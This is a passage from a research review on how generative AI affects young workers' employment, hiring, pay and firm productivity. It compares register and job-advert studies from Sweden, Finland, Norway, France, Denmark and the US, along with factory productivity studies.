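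Another of their results weakens the case for interest rates as an explanation. They calculated how much adverts in each occupation fell between the first quarter of 2022 and May to November that year, after the rate rise but before ChatGPT. The fall was unrelated to AI exposure, with a correlation of 0.04, which they take as evidence that AI and interest rates are separate influences. But if exposed occupations didn't lose more adverts than others when rates first rose, much of the 12% probably comes from comparing 2022 with 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic was distorting hiring.

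The test also provides little evidence about the 5.5%, because adverts don't show the age of the person hired. The gap between young and older workers opened in 2024, and the Riksbank started cutting rates that May. Remote work doesn't explain the Swedish adverts well either. After ChatGPT's release, exposure made no difference in occupations that people can easily do from home, but among other occupations, adverts fell by about 21% more in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. Lambert and Schindler's explanation for junior hiring in four English-speaking countries would imply the opposite pattern.

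### Finland

In *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026) repeated the American analysis with Finland's Incomes Register, a national database that the tax authority maintains. The data run to September 2025 and cover about 1.3 million private-sector employees a month. They found no sign that young workers in exposed jobs had fallen behind. Employment of 26- to 30-year-olds declined slightly, but by similar amounts in the most and least exposed occupations. Employment of workers over 50 rose by almost 20% at every level of exposure, so the researchers attribute the changes to an ageing workforce.

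The result was the same with the Eloundou score and with three measures based on conversations with Claude, including one for how much people use Claude to automate tasks. That automation measure strongly predicts young workers' losses in the American payroll data, but it had no predictive power in Finland. Pay also moved similarly across exposure groups. With firm-by-month controls, young workers' employment in exposed jobs grew slightly, if anything, compared with the least exposed jobs.

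That last comparison leaves out small firms. Kauhanen and Rouvinen copied the American rule of including only firms with at least ten employees in each of six age groups every month, which means at least 60 employees in total. The simpler headcounts don't have this restriction and show the same pattern, so the comparison is unlikely to have missed a large decline at small firms.

An earlier paper by the same economists, *Assessing Early Labour Market Effects of Generative AI* (2025), applied a different method, synthetic difference-in-differences, to data on all Finnish wage earners. This method weights the less exposed occupations so that their combined history matches that of the more exposed ones, then compares the two groups after ChatGPT's release. The paper found no statistically significant difference in employment or wages two years later.

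### Norway

Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, used Norwegian registers from 2015 to March 2025. They ran the within-firm comparison, a synthetic difference-in-differences between occupations, and a comparison of firms that were more or less exposed because of their mix of jobs. The estimates for young workers are mostly negative, as in Sweden and the United States, but all are small and none is robustly different from zero.

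Because their series is long, they could also repeat the synthetic comparison with a false, earlier release date for ChatGPT, a test that the Swedish and Finnish studies can't run over as many years. For most age groups, the false date produced a larger estimate than the real one. This suggests that at least part of the apparent decline after 2022 continues a trend that began before ChatGPT. Iacono said in Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* that it is too early to tell whether AI will make it harder for young people to enter exposed occupations.

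Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, use private-sector data that runs almost a year longer, to February 2026. Norwegian employers report the occupation of each job every month, so the codes don't go out of date as they do in the Swedish study. Since October 2022, employment has grown by 0.1% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.3% in the least exposed fifth. Among workers aged 21 to 30, employment in the most exposed fifth was 1.3% higher than if it had kept pace with the least exposed fifth at the same firm. The margin of error runs from about 3% lower to 5% higher, so a decline in this group as large as the Swedish one is unlikely.

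The number of software developers aged 21 to 30, however, fell by about 18% relative to the population of that age, close to the 20% fall among 22- to 25-year-old developers in the United States. Customer service shows a similar but smaller decline. Since the most exposed fifth as a whole didn't fall behind, other exposed occupations must have made up for these losses. Studies that choose a few occupations because AI is known to be good at them can therefore exaggerate AI's effect on exposed jobs in general.

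Hernæs and Kostøl then narrowed the age group to 22 to 25 and followed the American payroll study's rules for which firms to include. The most and least exposed jobs moved together until early 2025. The most exposed jobs began to fall behind that spring, and by February 2026 they were about 30% below the level they would have reached by keeping pace. This gap is larger than any within-firm estimate from the United States. But the average gap since ChatGPT's release is about 3%, with a margin of error from a 14% fall to an 8% rise. The two groups were also diverging before ChatGPT.

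Another reason to doubt the 30% is that people aged 22 to 25 make up a large part of the 21 to 30 group, so a fall that size should have been visible there, and it wasn't. The narrower analysis covers only full-time workers at larger firms, which may explain the difference. If the decline is confined to graduate recruitment at big companies, it would barely show in the wider group.

Hernæs and Kostøl also publish a monthly index on a public dashboard of how much faster employment has grown in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth. The index fell from +1.7 points to −0.2 over the year to February 2026, but its standard error is about 2 points, so the change could be noise. It covers ages 21 to 60, so it would be slow to reveal a problem that affected only new graduates.

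### France

The French evidence concerns hiring more than employment. *Generative AI* (October 2026), written for France's central bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that since the end of 2022, hires of young people on permanent contracts have fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily do or assist with. Fewer people have also been leaving permanent jobs. Firms that report using AI intensively have about the same total employment as others.

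Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that the study covers more than 1,500 occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at about 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hires in office occupations and notes that the jobs people do remotely tend to be the easiest to automate. The 28% figure therefore combines any effect of AI with any effect of remote work, as the American data do.

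Fewer permanent hires don't necessarily mean fewer young people in work. An employer that is unsure what AI will do to a job might offer a fixed-term contract first, which would make young people's work less secure without reducing the amount of it. The fall in departures also matters, because total employment can stay the same while openings decline. A firm of 100 people that used to hire 15 and lose 15 a year, and now hires 12 and loses 12, still employs 100 but offers three fewer openings a year to people who don't have a job yet.

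### Britain, Germany and Switzerland

Researchers elsewhere in Europe have mostly used other kinds of data or asked a slightly different question. Klein Teeselink's British study uses job adverts and online career profiles, and Lodefalk and colleagues list its main result as a 5.8% fall in junior roles. The study suggests that the decline isn't limited to the United States, but online profiles don't cover all workers and firms.

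A German study by Storm and colleagues combines administrative records with data on vacancies. As Kauhanen and Rouvinen summarise it, AI has caused no meaningful job losses on average, but workers with deep expertise have gained while the rest face a greater risk of displacement. The second group includes many beginners but also many older workers in routine jobs, so the result isn't directly comparable with estimates by age.

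In Switzerland, Goller and colleagues studied the apprenticeship market after ChatGPT's release and found that young people searched much less for openings in occupations that demand strong language and thinking skills. The number of signed contracts didn't fall straight away, but the quality of applicants for exposed jobs, such as commercial employee, did. If young people avoid an occupation because they expect AI to take it over, employment there can fall even if employers want as many beginners as before. None of the register studies can separate this effect from a fall in employers' demand, because a payroll record exists only when an employer and a worker have agreed to a job.

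### Why do neighbouring countries get different results?

The Swedish and Finnish results are the hardest pair to reconcile, because both countries have full registers and researchers in both followed the American design. The table compares the studies of jobs within the same firm.

| Study | Data end | Employers covered | Young workers in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues | June 2025 | All sectors, at least 5 staff | 5.5% fall, ages 22–25 |
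| Finland, Kauhanen and Rouvinen | September 2025 | Private, at least 10 staff in each age group | No fall |
| Norway, Facius and Iacono | March 2025 | All employers in the register | Small fall, not significant, ages 22–25 |
| Norway, Hernæs and Kostøl | February 2026 | Private, at least 20 staff | No fall, ages 21–30 |
| Norway, Hernæs and Kostøl | February 2026 | Private, at least 10 staff in each age group | About 30% fall by the end, very imprecise, ages 22–25 |

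**Exposure index and job mix.** The Swedish study uses DAIOE, which gives its highest scores to writers, statisticians and economists, while Kauhanen and Rouvinen's Finnish study uses the Eloundou score and Claude data. Sweden might also have more young people in the kinds of exposed job that are shrinking. To test both explanations, Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted the Swedish sample to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations, and switched to the Finnish study's preferred exposure measure. The decline barely changed. This is good evidence against both explanations, but reweighting can't correct an outdated occupation code. A graduate accountant recorded as a shop assistant would get a shop assistant's weight and exposure score.

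The two Norwegian studies may disagree because Facius and Iacono's data end just before Hernæs and Kostøl see a gap open among 22- to 25-year-olds. The length of the data can't explain the difference between Finland and Sweden, because the Finnish data run three months longer than the Swedish data and still show no effect.

Hiring a beginner whose job AI might soon do is riskier for an employer that can't easily dismiss staff. Klein Teeselink and Carey, cited by Hernæs and Kostøl, studied job adverts in 39 countries and find that exposure to AI reduces adverts more where employment protection is stricter. Strict rules could help explain why Swedish firms stopped hiring instead of dismissing people. But Norway also has strong protection, and its exposed jobs showed no clear decline before 2025. Norwegian unions and employers also negotiate wage floors, so any adjustment should affect jobs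 more than pay. Hernæs and Kostøl point out that the Nordic countries have similar institutions but different results, so institutions can't be the whole explanation.

**Training and age at entry.** Lodefalk and colleagues suggest that vocational training may steer young Finns into first jobs that are less exposed to AI. Reweighting the Swedish sample to match Finland's mix of occupations should have accounted for much of this. Age at entry matters more for comparisons with the United States. The median Swede finishes university at 27 or 28, and Finns also start their careers late, so a Nordic group aged 22 to 25 includes few graduates, who make up most of that age group in American office jobs. A fall in graduate hiring should therefore appear at ages 26 to 30, and it does in the Swedish data but not in the Finnish data.

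If AI causes the decline, countries that use it more should see a larger one, other things being equal. Norway had the highest rate of generative AI use at work in Europe in 2025, at 35% of workers compared with an EU average of 15%, according to Norwegian SciTech News. Finland's official survey reports that 37% of employed people used it for work that year, so the two sources evidently measure use somewhat differently, but it is clearly widespread in both countries. French firms report markedly lower adoption than firms elsewhere in the euro area, and Mouabbi and Stumpner (2026), in *Entreprises françaises*, find that neither firm size nor industry explains the difference. Yet permanent hires of young people have declined in France, while young people's employment has not declined in Finland.

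French adoption has since become widespread, at least among larger firms. In a Banque de France survey by Genre and Parpais (2026), 67% of firms with 20 or more employees said they used generative AI at the start of 2026, though this includes firms that were only experimenting. National adoption rates are a crude test, because the share of people who use a chatbot is weak evidence of whether employers have changed how they staff an office. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that young workers' employment in exposed occupations fell no more steeply at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not.

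Hernæs and Kostøl suggest instead that AI may have had much the same effect everywhere, while other shocks differed. Norway's central bank started raising interest rates in September 2021, seven months before Sweden's. Pandemic hiring booms also ended at different times, and the number of people in their early twenties changed differently from country to country. Each of these differences can open or close a gap between exposed and less exposed jobs. If so, something else could have offset a small AI effect in Finland, and the Swedish result could include a decline that had little to do with AI.

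## What happens to employment and pay where AI is actually adopted?

Three studies that compare adopters of AI with non-adopters have different results. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard find that pay, hours and employment changed by about the same amount in both groups. In the United States, Kharazian and colleagues find that the firms spending most on AI per employee grew faster after adopting it. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, find that junior employment fell at American firms that recruited people to build AI into their work. The Danish study uses official job records, while both American studies count employees from online career profiles.

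### Pay and hours of Danish chatbot users

The Danish study covers about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots are likely to affect early. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbots, supplied one and offered training, 93% had used a chatbot at work and 28% did so daily. Among workers whose employers did none of these, 41% had used one at work and 7% did so daily.

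Humlum and Vestergaard compare the earnings of chatbot users with those of non-users whose employers don't encourage chatbots. Their event study uses November 2022 as the baseline and holds occupation, age, gender and experience constant. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than the comparison group, and other users earned about 4% more. But both gaps existed before ChatGPT, so they reflect who takes up chatbots rather than an effect on pay. The same problem arose in earlier research on computers. In 1993 Alan Krueger reported that workers who used computers earned more, and DiNardo and Pischke later found a similar premium for workers who used pencils.

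After accounting for the older gaps, the researchers estimate an effect on earnings close to zero, with a margin of error that excludes average changes of more than 2%. They also find no effect on hourly wages, hours or the chance of having a job. Nor do they find an effect on earnings among daily chatbot users, people who had started using chatbots by late 2023, or people who report saving more than an hour a day. Software developers and marketing staff reported saving about 6% of their working hours, the most of any occupation, but their pay rose no faster than that of similar non-users, though estimates for single occupations are much less precise. Consistent with the records, 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

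The 2% limit depends partly on a modelling choice. Users' earnings were already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, so the researchers subtract a separate trend for users. This can also remove part of an effect that builds up gradually. The month-by-month estimates, which don't subtract the trend, still exclude changes of more than 3%.

### New tasks and changes of occupation

Chatbots changed what some people do at work. About 17% of users whose employers had taken initiatives on chatbots reported entirely new tasks because of them, compared with 8% of users whose employers had not. About a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking AI's output or making sure its use followed the rules, and about a quarter involved fitting AI into existing work. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported additional work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their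 students' use of it.

Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that employers have absorbed AI by reorganising tasks, which is why the effects don't appear in pay or headcount. Workers who report larger time savings are more likely to report new tasks, which fits this account. But workers reported both in the same questionnaire, and those enthusiastic about chatbots may overstate both.

Of the outcomes in the job records, only changes of occupation were associated with chatbot use. By December 2024, users had increased their hours in their current occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, which means that more of them had moved into it since ChatGPT's release. The link is strongest in IT support and, less clearly, among office clerks. It is absent for teachers and accountants, who need years of formal training to enter their occupations. Users who switched had moved into better-paid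 occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers.

Chatbots may make it easier to change occupation by supplying knowledge that newcomers lack, or people who have just changed occupation may use chatbots more because they need more help. The researchers acknowledge both explanations, but they treat the lack of a gap before November 2022 as evidence of a real effect. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who changed occupation in 2021 would have learned the job by 2024 and would no longer need the help. The 12 points are not an estimate of AI's effect either, since people often change occupation for better pay whether or not they use a chatbot.

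### Young workers at workplaces that encourage chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard compare workplaces that encourage chatbot use with those that don't. Total employment has changed by similar amounts in both groups since November 2022, and the margin of error again excludes differences of more than 2%. Hiring, departures, and the hours of people who worked at these workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left, also changed similarly in both groups.

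Young Danes have lost ground in several exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, law and marketing. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up about 8% of employment in the 11 occupations, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. It fell no faster at encouraging workplaces, and the margin of error excludes an additional fall of more than a third of a point. Since about 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, they could account for at most

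0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points

of the decline, or just under a quarter of it.

This is good evidence against the idea that employers stopped hiring beginners after giving their staff chatbots, but much weaker evidence that AI didn't reduce hiring in some other way.

### What the Danish comparison could miss

The researchers know an employer's policy only from what its workers report. Workers who said their employer encouraged chatbot use were 36 percentage points more likely to have used a chatbot than other workers, but only 14 points more likely to use one daily. If AI affects headcount only through daily use, this comparison would show about a seventh of the effect. To partly correct for errors in the reports, the researchers replace each worker's answer with those of colleagues at the same workplace, which depend less on one person's mistake or enthusiasm. The gap then doubles to 73 points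 for any use and rises to 22 points for daily use, but the employment results still show no effect.

They also looked for effects on non-adopters:

- Non-users earned about the same whether or not their employer encouraged chatbots, compared with their earnings before ChatGPT.
- Of the non-users, 99.5% said that chatbots had not affected their pay.
- The 11 occupations together kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark.
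- A model of the labour market implies that adopters can affect other firms only if their own pay, employment or output changes, and the first two haven't.

These arguments against large effects through competition between firms are reasonable, but the model doesn't include expectations. If managers at workplaces that encourage AI use and at those that don't are equally likely to leave junior posts empty because they expect AI to do the work, the comparison shows no effect. The stable 20% share doesn't rule this out, because it covers workers of all ages. Humlum and Vestergaard name such hiring freezes and the state of the economy as possible causes of the decline among young workers.

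The sample also leaves out some of the people AI might have harmed most. Everyone in the survey worked in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so someone who lost a customer-support job in 2023 and left the field could not take part. A workplace that had closed its whole support team could not be sampled for that occupation. Following earlier staff through the registers helps, but only at workplaces that still employed someone in the occupation in 2024.

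The survey doesn't record when each worker or employer adopted chatbots, so the researchers measure every change starting from ChatGPT's release. Many employers restricted ChatGPT at first, and some that encouraged chatbots in late 2024 had probably done so for only a few months.

The records also end in December 2024. About 80% of chatbot users in the survey used ChatGPT, and the labour-market model assumes that AI adds to output only when a worker prompts it. AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, spread through firms in 2025 and 2026. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 23% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents in at least one business function. The Danish result covers two years of chatbot use, so it offers little evidence about how agents affect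 employment.

### American firms that spend heavily on AI

Two employees of Ramp and one of Revelio Labs wrote the American spending study, using their employers' data. Of its 21,559 firms, 15,926 never adopted AI. Kharazian and colleagues grouped the other 5,633 by how much they spent on AI per employee in the first three months after adoption. The top third spent an average of about $34 a month per employee, and the rest about $3. If a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month, $3 per employee pays for about one subscription for every seven employees.

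Adopters were already growing faster than firms that never adopted, so the researchers compare each adopter with firms in the same spending group that adopted later, using data on those firms only from the months before they adopted. Over the first two years, headcount at heavy spenders was 10.2% higher on average than at the comparison firms, and entry-level headcount was 12% higher. Neither changed significantly at lighter spenders. The gap for heavy spenders widened from about 2% after three months to 21% after a year and 57% after two, though few firms were observed for that long.

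Heavy spenders were unusual before they bought any AI. They had 27 employees on average, and 64% were in information, finance or professional services. Their headcount had grown by a median of 8.9% in the year before adoption, compared with 5.4% at lighter spenders and 1.6% at firms that never adopted. Comparing them with later heavy spenders removes much, but not all, of this difference. The two groups already differed significantly in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, while chance alone would produce fewer than one such month on average.

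These checks also miss firms that start growing just as they adopt AI, such as a start-up that raises money and spends it on both engineers and AI subscriptions. About a third of the adopters had venture-capital backing, compared with under a tenth of the firms that never adopted AI.

The amounts involved make it more plausible that these firms were already expanding and spent a little of their money on AI than that AI caused the hiring. A firm with 27 employees that spends $34 a month on AI for each of them spends about $11,000 a year. Growing by 10% means hiring 2.7 more people, who cost about $340,000 a year at these firms' average salary of $126,000. AI could still have caused the hiring if it made the firm's main product much cheaper to develop.

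The growth is also limited to a small part of the sample. By sector, it is statistically significant only in information, which includes software and media companies. The heavy spenders employed about 44,000 people before adoption and the lighter spenders about 768,000. Applying each group's estimate to its staff gives about 4,500 more jobs at heavy spenders and 4,600 fewer at lighter ones, so the total is roughly unchanged. The lighter group's estimate is too imprecise to establish this, but the calculation doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that their results counter predictions of broad job losses.

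### American firms that recruit people to build in AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger also use Revelio's career profiles, which cover about 65 million workers at 281,000 American firms from 2015 to March 2025. They searched 199 million job adverts for terms related to generative AI, then used a language model to pick out those for roles that involved building the technology into the firm's work. They count the 10,433 firms that posted at least one such advert as adopters. These firms are 3.7% of the sample but account for 16% of its jobs, and have 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at other firms.

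Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% below where it would have been had it kept pace with other firms. Senior employment continued to grow faster at adopters than at other firms, as it had since 2015. Fewer juniors left adopters, but junior hiring fell by more, so junior employment declined. The decline was concentrated in occupations highly exposed to AI.

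Hosseini and Lichtinger then compared juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, and again found a relative fall of about 9% in junior employment. A firm-wide slump therefore can't explain the result, but something that affects juniors in particular could. One possibility is remote work, which Lambert and Schindler link to lower junior hiring and which is common in information and professional services, where more than half of the adopters are. Hosseini and Lichtinger control for differences between broad sectors, but not for differences in remote work within them. They also found no evidence that adopters' junior employment responds more strongly to unexpected interest-rate changes.

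The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, when most of the firms labelled as adopters had not yet advertised for anyone to integrate AI. The researchers suggest that these firms cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. That is possible, but the end of the pandemic hiring boom at technology firms would have produced the same timing.

A second test dates adoption from each firm's first such advert. It shows no significant gap in the two years before the advert, a decline starting about six months after it, and an 8% fall after two years. This is better evidence that adoption matters. But the two-year figure can only come from firms that had advertised by early 2023, a small minority of the 10,433.

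The researchers also looked at the tasks listed in about 355,000 job adverts from 1,000 firms. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do disappeared from junior adverts more often at firms that adopted AI than at other firms, but this did not happen in senior adverts. The result for juniors is only marginally significant in most versions of the test. If AI helped beginners take on harder work, tasks that seniors used to do might be expected to move into junior jobs, but they didn't.

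### Why the results differ

The two American studies reach different results on junior employment, although both take headcounts from Revelio and define junior posts as those in the lowest two of its seven seniority levels. The choice of comparison group doesn't explain the difference either, because junior headcount is still about 12% higher at heavy spenders when Kharazian and colleagues compare them with firms that never adopted AI. The most obvious remaining difference is which firms count as adopters.

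| Adopters | Average staff | Records end | Total employment | Junior employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots | Not reported | December 2024 | No difference | No difference in the share aged 22–25 |
| US firms spending most on AI per employee | 27 | February 2026 | 10% higher | 12% higher |
| Other US firms paying for AI | 193 | February 2026 | No significant change | No significant change |
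| US firms advertising for AI integrators | 546 | March 2025 | Not estimated | 9% lower |

Both American results could be effects of AI. A software company with 27 employees has a tiny share of its market, so if AI makes its product cheaper to develop, it can sell much more and needs more people of every kind. A company with 546 employees may have less room to grow, and may use AI for the simple tasks it used to give to junior staff. But the firms' circumstances could produce the same pattern without AI. Newly funded start-ups hire quickly, and large technology firms that hired too many people in 2021 cut back on junior staff. Neither study rules this out, so they don't show that AI creates junior jobs at small firms and destroys them at large ones.

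The findings of no effect are easier to reconcile. At both the American firms that spent little on AI and the Danish workplaces, staff gained access to chatbots and headcount barely changed. The French central bank's study also found that firms using AI intensively had about the same total employment as others. Buying chatbots for staff seems to have had little effect on a firm's headcount, at least in the first two years.

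The Danish result and the fall in junior employment at American adopters could also both be true because few employers advertise for an AI integrator, while many encourage chatbot use. If a tenth of the Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots had cut their young staff by 9%, the share of young workers across all the encouraging workplaces would have fallen by only about 0.07 percentage points, too little for the study to detect. Humlum and Vestergaard separately examined workplaces that combined encouragement with a company chatbot and training, and found no effect, but even these employers may have changed less than a firm that hires specialists to redesign its work.

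Firms can also change the work they hire for without changing how many people they employ. Wang and colleagues used a language model to rate how much of the work in 9.4 million American job adverts from 2021 to mid-2025 could be sped up by AI. From the third quarter of 2023, the average rating fell below its earlier level. About 52% of the fall came from firms advertising fewer of the jobs most exposed to AI, and 39.5% from changes to the tasks in similar jobs. Both kinds of change mattered in junior adverts. The adverts don't show which firms use AI, so this is not evidence about adopters, but it suggests that a study of headcount could find no change even when the work had changed.

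Some of the work that AI replaces may never have appeared in employment records. Ryan Stevens, who coauthored the Ramp study, found in earlier work that firms that had spent heavily on online freelancers later adopted AI more intensively and cut their freelance spending. Each dollar cut from freelance spending was associated with about three cents more spending on AI. A firm that replaces its freelance translators with a chatbot would show no change in employment in any of these studies, because freelancers are not on its payroll.

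## How do productivity and organisation change in firms that adopt AI?

American factories that used AI in 2021 were slightly less productive than similar factories that didn't, while a study of European firms found that output per worker was about 4% higher at firms that adopted AI. The studies cover different kinds of AI and measure productivity differently. The European estimate relies on a seriously doubtful instrumental variable, as does an estimated 44% productivity loss for a small group of the American factories.

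### From a firm's accounts to a productivity figure

Labour productivity is output per worker. Firms' accounts record money rather than units produced, so researchers use either revenue per employee or value added per employee, which is revenue minus what the firm buys from other firms. The choice matters because if a firm dismisses its payroll clerks and pays a contractor to do the same work, its revenue per employee rises although nobody works more efficiently.

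Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output that labour, capital and materials leave unexplained. Its growth is approximately

TFP growth = output growth − (s_L × labour growth + s_K × capital growth + s_M × materials growth)

where each s is that input's share of costs. Suppose output grows by 6%, labour by 2%, capital by 10% and materials by 4%, with shares of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The inputs explain 0.6 + 2 + 2 = 4.6 points of the growth, so TFP rose by 1.4%, although output per worker rose by about 4%. Both measures miss gains that a firm passes on to its customers. If AI lets each worker produce 5% more and the firm cuts its prices by 5%, revenue per worker stays the same.

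Adopting AI also takes work that accounts don't treat as investment. Suppose each of a firm's 100 workers produces $100,000 of value added a year, and ten of them spend the first year cleaning up data, training colleagues and redesigning procedures. The accounts still show 100 workers, but value added falls from $10 million to $9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the firm has built up valuable know-how. Two years later all 100 workers are back at their normal jobs, and the know-how raises value added to $11 million. Measured productivity is now 10% above its starting level, which overstates the gain because the accounts leave out the investment that produced it. This fall and later rise is the productivity J-curve, which Brynjolfsson and two co-authors described in 2021 using data on listed American firms.

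Productivity can also follow a J-curve without any accounting problem if the new system disrupts production and the firm actually produces less for a while.

### American factories before ChatGPT

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (*The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, 2025) argue that real disruption explains most of the early loss in manufacturing. They linked a compulsory Census Bureau survey of plant managers to production records for about 28,500 plants, averaging 172 employees. The survey covers 2021, so AI means tools such as machine vision, robots that learn and software that schedules production, not chatbots. About 23% of the plants used any of these tools. The researchers combined the survey answers into an index of AI use and measured the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase.

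Plants one standard deviation higher on the index had about 10% more value added, but this advantage disappears among plants of similar size in the same industry. With a further control for machinery and buildings, their total factor productivity (TFP) is 1.33% lower, with a confidence interval from roughly zero to a loss of nearly 3%. Without the control for capital, the estimate is −0.3%. Plants that use more AI own more equipment, which should raise output per worker, but their output per worker is no higher.

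Struggling plants may also have turned to AI. Plants with lower labour productivity in 2019 used somewhat more AI in 2021, though the link is only weakly significant. McElheran and colleagues partly address this problem with a second dataset, comparing each of about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2017 with itself in 2012. Assuming that almost no firm used AI in 2012, they find that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use by 2017 was associated with about 1.9% lower TFP and about 2.6% lower sales. This comparison removes permanent differences between firms, but not the effects of setbacks during those five years.

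### Where the 44% loss comes from

Better-run plants may adopt AI more readily, which would hide some of its costs. To deal with this, McElheran and colleagues use an instrument taken from the survey's question about obstacles to AI. About 12% of managers named a lack of AI expertise, and the instrument is whether a manager did not name it. Plants whose managers didn't name it scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their labour productivity was 6.4 log points lower. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of a full standard deviation:

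−6.4 / 0.083 ≈ −77 log points

This is a fall of 54%. The same method gives a 44% loss in TFP, with a margin of error from 13 to 65%. It also gives a profit loss of about $11 million, as much as the average plant earns in a year.

The instrument can only show the effect on plants that use AI heavily because their managers see no lack of expertise, which the researchers estimate are about 3% of the sample. These plants are more likely than average to belong to a firm with several plants, but 60% less likely to be highly digitalised, so they may have lacked the data that AI systems need. McElheran and colleagues warn against treating the 44% as typical. In the abstract of an earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, they claimed to have found causal evidence, but in the December 2025 version they describe the instrument as one part of a larger body of evidence.

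The estimate is doubtful even for that 3%. The instrument treats 88% of managers alike, including those who said that AI cost too much or had no use in their plant. Some of them had probably never looked into AI. A manager who names missing expertise may have investigated AI seriously, and such managers may run better plants. McElheran and colleagues control for management practices and the share of graduates, but these controls may not capture the whole difference. Because the calculation divides by 0.083, each point of productivity difference unrelated to AI adds 12 points to the estimated effect.

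The researchers tested whether the instrument affects productivity only through AI by looking at two groups where it doesn't predict AI use, plants that make small batches to order and firms with a single plant. If AI is the only channel, the instrument should be unrelated to productivity in both groups. The estimates are −2.1 and −1.1 log points, neither distinguishable from zero. But their margins of error extend to about −8 and −7, so the test can't rule out a direct link as large as the 6.4 points in the full sample. The losses of 1.33% and 1.9% better describe what happened at ordinary factories.

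### Inventories, robots and whiteboards

McElheran and colleagues also looked for signs that AI disrupted production. Using the same instrument, they estimate that one standard deviation more AI use adds $2.9 million to the yearly change in a plant's stock of half-finished goods, increases its number of robots by about half and reduces its employment by about 43%. Managers might hold more half-finished goods because they don't yet trust a new process to run without stopping. The sizes of these estimates are as doubtful as the 44%, but the increase in stocks would be hard to explain if the productivity loss were only an accounting effect.

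The losses come mostly from plants more than 25 years old. In these plants, AI use was also associated with a decline in structured management practices, such as having ordinary workers review performance figures and making sure they know the production targets. An earlier study of a car factory shows why this decline could matter. Workers wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to improve the process for everyone on the line. If an AI monitoring system replaces the whiteboards, the plant may lose that knowledge before the system is good enough to make up for the loss.

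McElheran and colleagues estimate that losing these practices lowers TFP at older plants by 32%. They conclude that this explains about half of the total 68% loss. But percentage losses multiply rather than add, so the comparison should use log points. On that scale, losing them accounts for about 40 of 113 points, or about a third.

The data on firms show a similar age pattern without relying on the instrument. Combining the researchers' estimates gives

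change in productivity ≈ 7.9 − 3.07 × ln(firm's age) percent

for one standard deviation more AI use. A firm aged 10 gains about 0.8%, a firm aged 13 breaks even, and a firm aged 25 loses about 2%. Firms that were trying to enter new markets or develop new products also lost less than others, whereas competing on low prices made no significant difference.

The evidence for the rising part of the J-curve is weaker. Between 2017 and 2021, firms whose AI use was one standard deviation higher in 2017 grew about 0.8% more in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in labour productivity. This productivity gain is less than a fifth of the earlier 1.9% loss, so the average adopter probably hadn't recovered by 2021. Labour productivity reportedly grew about 2% more at young businesses, but the paper's formula gives that figure only for a firm about a year old. At age ten the gain is 0.8%.

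These growth figures leave out firms that closed before 2021, so the losses of firms that spent heavily on AI and then went bankrupt don't count against the later gains. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term results are probably too favourable for reasons like this. The survey also doesn't record when each firm adopted AI, so nobody can tell from these data how long the dip lasts.

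Some of the benefit may appear at other plants of the same firm. The researchers estimate that plants without AI are about 40% more productive per worker if other plants in their firm use it. If so, comparing plants with and without AI would overstate the loss to the firm. But the instrument for this estimate is the number of other plants in the firm whose managers didn't report a lack of expertise. That number tends to be higher in firms with many plants, which may be more productive for other reasons.

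### Growth at French adopters

In the French data, firms grew after adopting AI but did not produce more per worker. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, linked a national survey of firms' technology to employers' job records and company balance sheets. They used difference-in-differences to compare 232 firms that adopted AI between 2017 and 2020 with 636 that didn't, following both groups from 2014. Employment and sales both rose by about 5% at adopters relative to the other firms.

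If sales and staff both rise by 5%, sales per employee stay the same. Aghion and colleagues suggest that AI made the firms more productive and that this let them expand. Flat sales per employee would be consistent with that if the firms passed the gains on in lower prices, but the figures would look the same if the firms had won more customers and bought AI while they were expanding. The study has no instrumental variable, and the researchers name such changes in demand as its main limitation. Adopters also differed from non-adopters from the start, with 108 employees on average compared with 35, and three times the share of engineers.

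In occupations that researchers had classed as replaceable by AI, employment grew at firms that used AI for production or computer security and fell slightly at firms that used it for administration. The sample has only 232 adopters across seven types of use, so some of these groups must be small. The overall mix of occupations barely changed, according to the appendix by Aghion and colleagues, so adopters seem to have hired more people of every kind instead of reorganising around AI.

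### Four percent more output per worker in Europe

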